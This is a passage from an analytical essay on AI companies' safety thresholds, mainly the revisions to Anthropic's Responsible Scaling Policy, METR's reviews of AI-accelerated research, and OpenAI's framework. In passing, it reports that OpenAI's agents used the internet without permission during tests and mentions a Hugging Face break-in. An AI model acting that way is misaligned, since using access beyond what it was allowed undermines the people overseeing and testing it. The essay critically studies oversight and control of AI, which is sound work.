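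That comparison is too lenient on OpenAI's on-call staff in one respect, because OpenAI's agents had used the internet without permission, which is a much stronger signal than having access to it. The occasions should also be judged together if they share a cause. Fixing the faulty test environment once would have removed the access in every later run, so it makes sense to weigh one repair against three break-ins. An alert that seems too minor to justify stopping a test may still justify finding out how the model got online.

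Hindsight matters least in judging the missing classifiers, because a switched-off filter is a fault whether or not anyone exploits it, and staff can recognise the fault without predicting anyone's behaviour.

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the June 2025 account may reflect hindsight bias, because the people who made it knew about the attack. A better test would mix that account with about 200 others reviewed in the same period, remove the names and outcomes, and give them all to experienced reviewers who do not recognise the case. If they would refer that account and only a few others, the old standard was clearly too strict. If they would refer it along with 150 of the others, the new standard catches it only by catching most of the others too. If they would not refer it, the chats did not contain enough information, and changing the standard would not have helped.

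The company can run such a test only if it has kept the cases it dismissed, and keeping them conflicts with users' interest in having their data deleted. That conflict doesn't excuse a company for failing to keep the alerts it dismissed about its own models.

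## Revising thresholds as models approach them

A company sometimes has to move a threshold, as OpenAI did when it began referring violent chats to the police more often. A threshold can also be too strict, as Anthropic decided its 2023 limit on autonomous models was. But a company learns the most about a threshold when a model is about to cross it, which is also when the company gains the most by moving the threshold.

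Suppose a company has promised to withhold any model that scores above 60 on a biology test, and its new model scores 64. Staff recheck the test, find that many of the answers are in ordinary textbooks, raise the limit to 70, and release the model. They may be right that the original limit was too strict for those questions. But if the model had scored 55, nobody would have looked for flaws, and one that made the test too lenient would have remained. A company that examines its thresholds only when they block a release will mostly find reasons to relax them, even if each correction is honest.

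### Signs of a correction and signs of a retreat

Outsiders can most easily check whether a company announced a threshold change before it had the test result. Staff who do not know a score cannot fit the threshold to it. But developers forecast their models' scores and may know months ahead that the next model will cross the threshold, so an early announcement protects less than it seems to. If the company changes the threshold after seeing the result, it can judge the current model under both the old and new thresholds and publish both results.

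The reasons for changing a threshold matter more than the timing. Evidence that a danger is smaller than staff had thought is a good reason to raise a threshold. If safeguards turn out to be expensive, or competitors turn out to have none, that is not evidence of how dangerous the model is. It may still justify changing what the company does at the threshold, but the company should then admit that it is accepting a risk it had promised to avoid.

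It also helps to look at several revisions together. If errors in both directions are equally common and the company looks equally hard for both, six revisions would all loosen the policy about one time in 64. Such a run is more likely if the company deliberately started out strict, so it needs an explanation but does not prove bad faith.

A change to a threshold deserves more trust if someone with nothing to gain from it had to approve it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in the company, but the board only has to consult it. Anthropic may also publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand.

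### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's policy is a good case for these tests because the company publishes a list of changes with each version. Five of the nine versions appeared between February and July 2026.

| Version | What it loosened | What it tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint; dropped a fixed sixfold buffer below thresholds; doubled the testing interval for fine-tuning to six months | A threshold for AI research; a duty to show that a model is far enough below each threshold |
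| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the security standard | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; made stronger future security a recommendation | Regular Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals |
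| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Required more help from a model before the threshold for novel weapons applies | Counted smaller disasters under that threshold; let the Trust order outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; let fewer employees see the unredacted Risk Reports | A duty to disclose that a public report has redactions |

Most of the changes in 2024 came from experience with the policy. For example, testing every three months had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is a fair reason to lengthen the interval, even though doing so relaxes the rule.

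Version 2.2 does worse because it only loosened the policy and took effect in the month when Anthropic first had to meet the standard in question. Anthropic did explain the change in terms of danger. It expected the biological threat to come from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak is more likely to make possible than a theft by an employee.

Anthropic lowered the level of harm in its threshold for novel weapons but raised the level of capability. In February 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May it has covered disasters comparable to COVID-19, but only if the model can replace rare specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The change could make one model more likely to cross the threshold and another less likely, so nobody can tell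 from the wording alone whether Anthropic became more cautious.

### What version 3.0 withdrew

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) splits that commitment into two lists. The first describes what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its present protections against biological and chemical weapons. The second recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It includes the more demanding items, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model.

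The main argument for the split is that the risk to the public depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Whether that follows depends on how competitors would behave. Suppose three developers each add a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, or about 6 percent in total. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4 percent. Pausing makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other two above 3 percent, perhaps because they lose the benefit of the paused developer's research. Anthropic gives reasons to expect such an effect but no estimate of its size.

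Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its models were repeatedly in a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could show neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. Researchers at RAND had concluded that no company could yet protect against the most capable governments. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

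Some promises now depend on what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match them or do better, and to delay until it can |
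| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careless, falls between the first two. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, though since April it has said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table.

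Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, outlines his defence of it. He acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause, and argues that adequate regulation does not look likely. Another justification for the new version is that the old one gave Anthropic a reason never to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force it to stop.

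Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company will not keep. They also point out that the promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

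Critics answer that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm. The escape clause was in a footnote, and as Williams and Freund concede, the company did not correct that belief. Anyone who relied on the old promise now has less reason to rely on the new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, expects leading companies to change or ignore any threshold that a model crosses without apparent harm. He wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a commitment they can drop in such cases does little to constrain them.

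The critics are right that this was a withdrawal. Anthropic's reasons show that the promise was burdensome and hard to keep alone, not that the danger was smaller than it had thought. A company that withdraws a promise for such reasons should admit it openly, and Anthropic did explain itself openly. It is harder to say whether the decision was wise. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They suggest that it could have added promises that are easy to keep whatever competitors do, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain level.

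### Defining a doubled rate of progress

The most closely watched threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that does AI research. Faster research would bring every other danger sooner, perhaps before anyone had prepared for it. Anthropic added the threshold in 2024 and divided it into two levels in 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of a junior researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

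Version 3.0 kept only the higher level, defined as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The timing was poor because models were approaching the lower level, and Anthropic had already found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had reached it. Anthropic had promised to make a full argument at that level that it had reduced the risks acceptably. It now only recommends that the industry make a similar argument.

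Since July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what the staff cost. Or progress might accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI.
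- That is also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

"Twice the rate" of progress is easy to misread because yearly gains multiply. In the policy's example, a developer uses three times as much compute each year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, for a combined gain of 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so doubling the rate means achieving an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than the 18-fold gain that doubling 9 would suggest.

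Doubling researchers' productivity would not achieve this either. If compute still triples, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is normally three years' worth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to try out their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

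pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments).

With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace by √2, or about 1.4. The yearly gain then rises from 9-fold to about 14-fold, which makes overall progress only about 21 percent faster.

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help to sustain a doubled rate of progress. She guesses, with great uncertainty, that this now takes about a tenfold speed-up of each researcher. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to her guess, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work.

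July's revision also covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the pace of progress, and AI brings it back to normal. AI has then doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but by Anthropic's definition the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that progress in this case might well stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That makes sense if the danger is speed, but a company in this position would be just as exposed to the danger of people losing track of research done mostly by machines, without meeting the threshold.

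### What the evidence showed in 2026

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material, and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support the claim. The report relied on a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced the researchers.

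METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and nobody had reported the model automating a whole field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. It kept the same verdict on the evidence in its updated text, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

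In the August report, Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is, because its best tests of research tasks had become saturated. The published text acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall "seems plausible".

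METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a yearly gain of about 76-fold, against a threshold of 81-fold. The public version gave the acceleration as "less than 2", which was accurate but left readers with little idea of how small the gap was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers concerned at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it in July.

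In a broader study published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In the policy's example, that range corresponds to a yearly gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold. Because 81-fold falls within it, the estimate can't establish whether the company is above or below that level.

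Mowshowitz also notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so outsiders who wait for public launches will see it late.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see its unredacted version, read the same findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers have little way to settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Openness about this danger carries a real risk, because publishing evidence of acceleration could cause more of it.

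### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and gave its next judgments in its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met.

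The system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated a day before that last filing. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, which Anthropic does not think is close to replacing its research staff, while the filing is about the company's rate of progress. The policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects, and Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. If its latest year had brought a 65-fold gain and it expected a 100-fold gain in the next, it could truthfully report both that no model had crossed the line and that it had met the threshold.

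Letting a developer base a determination on expectations is sensible when the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the faster research behind them has already happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, and when. Publishing even a rough forecast, with a date by which it should come true, would let readers check later whether the determination had been a false alarm.

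Little changed immediately. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. At this threshold, the company plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of danger. These projects are useful, but the policy sets no deadline for them, and none of them requires work to stop. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August were much closer to a full trigger.

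Even the duty to get an outside review may not apply yet. It covers heavily redacted Risk Reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has attributed crossing the threshold to its pace and to models that do not yet exist. The promises that depend on competitors might apply, since the first of them also covers a company that will "imminently develop" such a model. But Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else was close to developing one. METR has nevertheless reviewed the sections on automated research in both Risk Reports, though a full review under the policy would cover every section.

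Both sides of the argument over version 3.0 can cite this episode. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep quiet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its own successors. Anthropic still declared the threshold met without waiting for proof, as defenders of a less punishing policy would have predicted. The law against misleading investors may also have encouraged the declaration. Critics can reply that the declaration was easy to make because it had so few consequences.

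### Rules that depend less on a judged line

Companies and reviewers can argue for months about whether progress has doubled, so it helps to have rules that do not depend on the answer. OpenAI's rule, for example, is to prepare safety documentation before every major training run. Staff can use the planned compute to decide which runs are major, without first having to decide whether a model is dangerous.

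Documents written at that stage cannot include tests of the finished model. They are useful because they record what staff expect the model to be able to do, so that others can compare the forecast with the result. They can lead to a run being stopped only if someone who reads them has the power to refuse it. Otherwise, staff could come to treat them as forms to fill in.

A fixed waiting period stops a developer from using a much stronger model to help build the next one until the period ends. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

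The right length for the wait depends on what people are supposed to do during it. METR had access to Anthropic's data for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, and published a week later, so a wait of 60 to 90 days roughly fits a thorough outside assessment. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days. A wait of 14 days would be too short even for that, though it may be enough for the company's own staff to run tests and turn on monitoring.

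A developer also gives up more by waiting as progress speeds up. If it made no progress for ninety days, about a quarter of a year, it would give up a gain of about 1.7-fold at a yearly gain of 9-fold, and a threefold gain at 81-fold. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, but developers would be most tempted to shorten the wait when outsiders most needed the time.

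That is a reason to require the wait by law, so that no company falls behind by observing it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most such slowdowns unless the whole industry takes part. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) set METR's finding beside Amodei's calls to slow down. The two are consistent if he thinks a slowdown works only when everyone joins, but Anthropic keeps accelerating until then.

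A waiting period still needs a definition of "much stronger", and a developer could avoid the wait by releasing many improvements that are each too small to count. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would prevent this.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

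The public acknowledgement is valuable because it prevents the company from lowering a standard quietly. But OpenAI would be adjusting its standard in response to a rival's behaviour, and it alone would decide whether the conditions were met. "More protective" is also a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards. If a competitor's filter stopped 10 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 95 percent to 20 and still keep this part of the promise. Protection would then depend almost entirely on the condition about overall risk, which is the hardest one for outsiders to check.

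OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because of the Hugging Face break-in, and the new rules will cover a level that Astra has already reached. The summer's events exposed real gaps, so this timing alone does not make the new rules suspect. A useful check will be to apply them to the August evidence on Astra. If Astra would no longer count as Critical, or if the new rules would have allowed all the work that OpenAI restricted, the company should explain which findings about the danger justify the difference.
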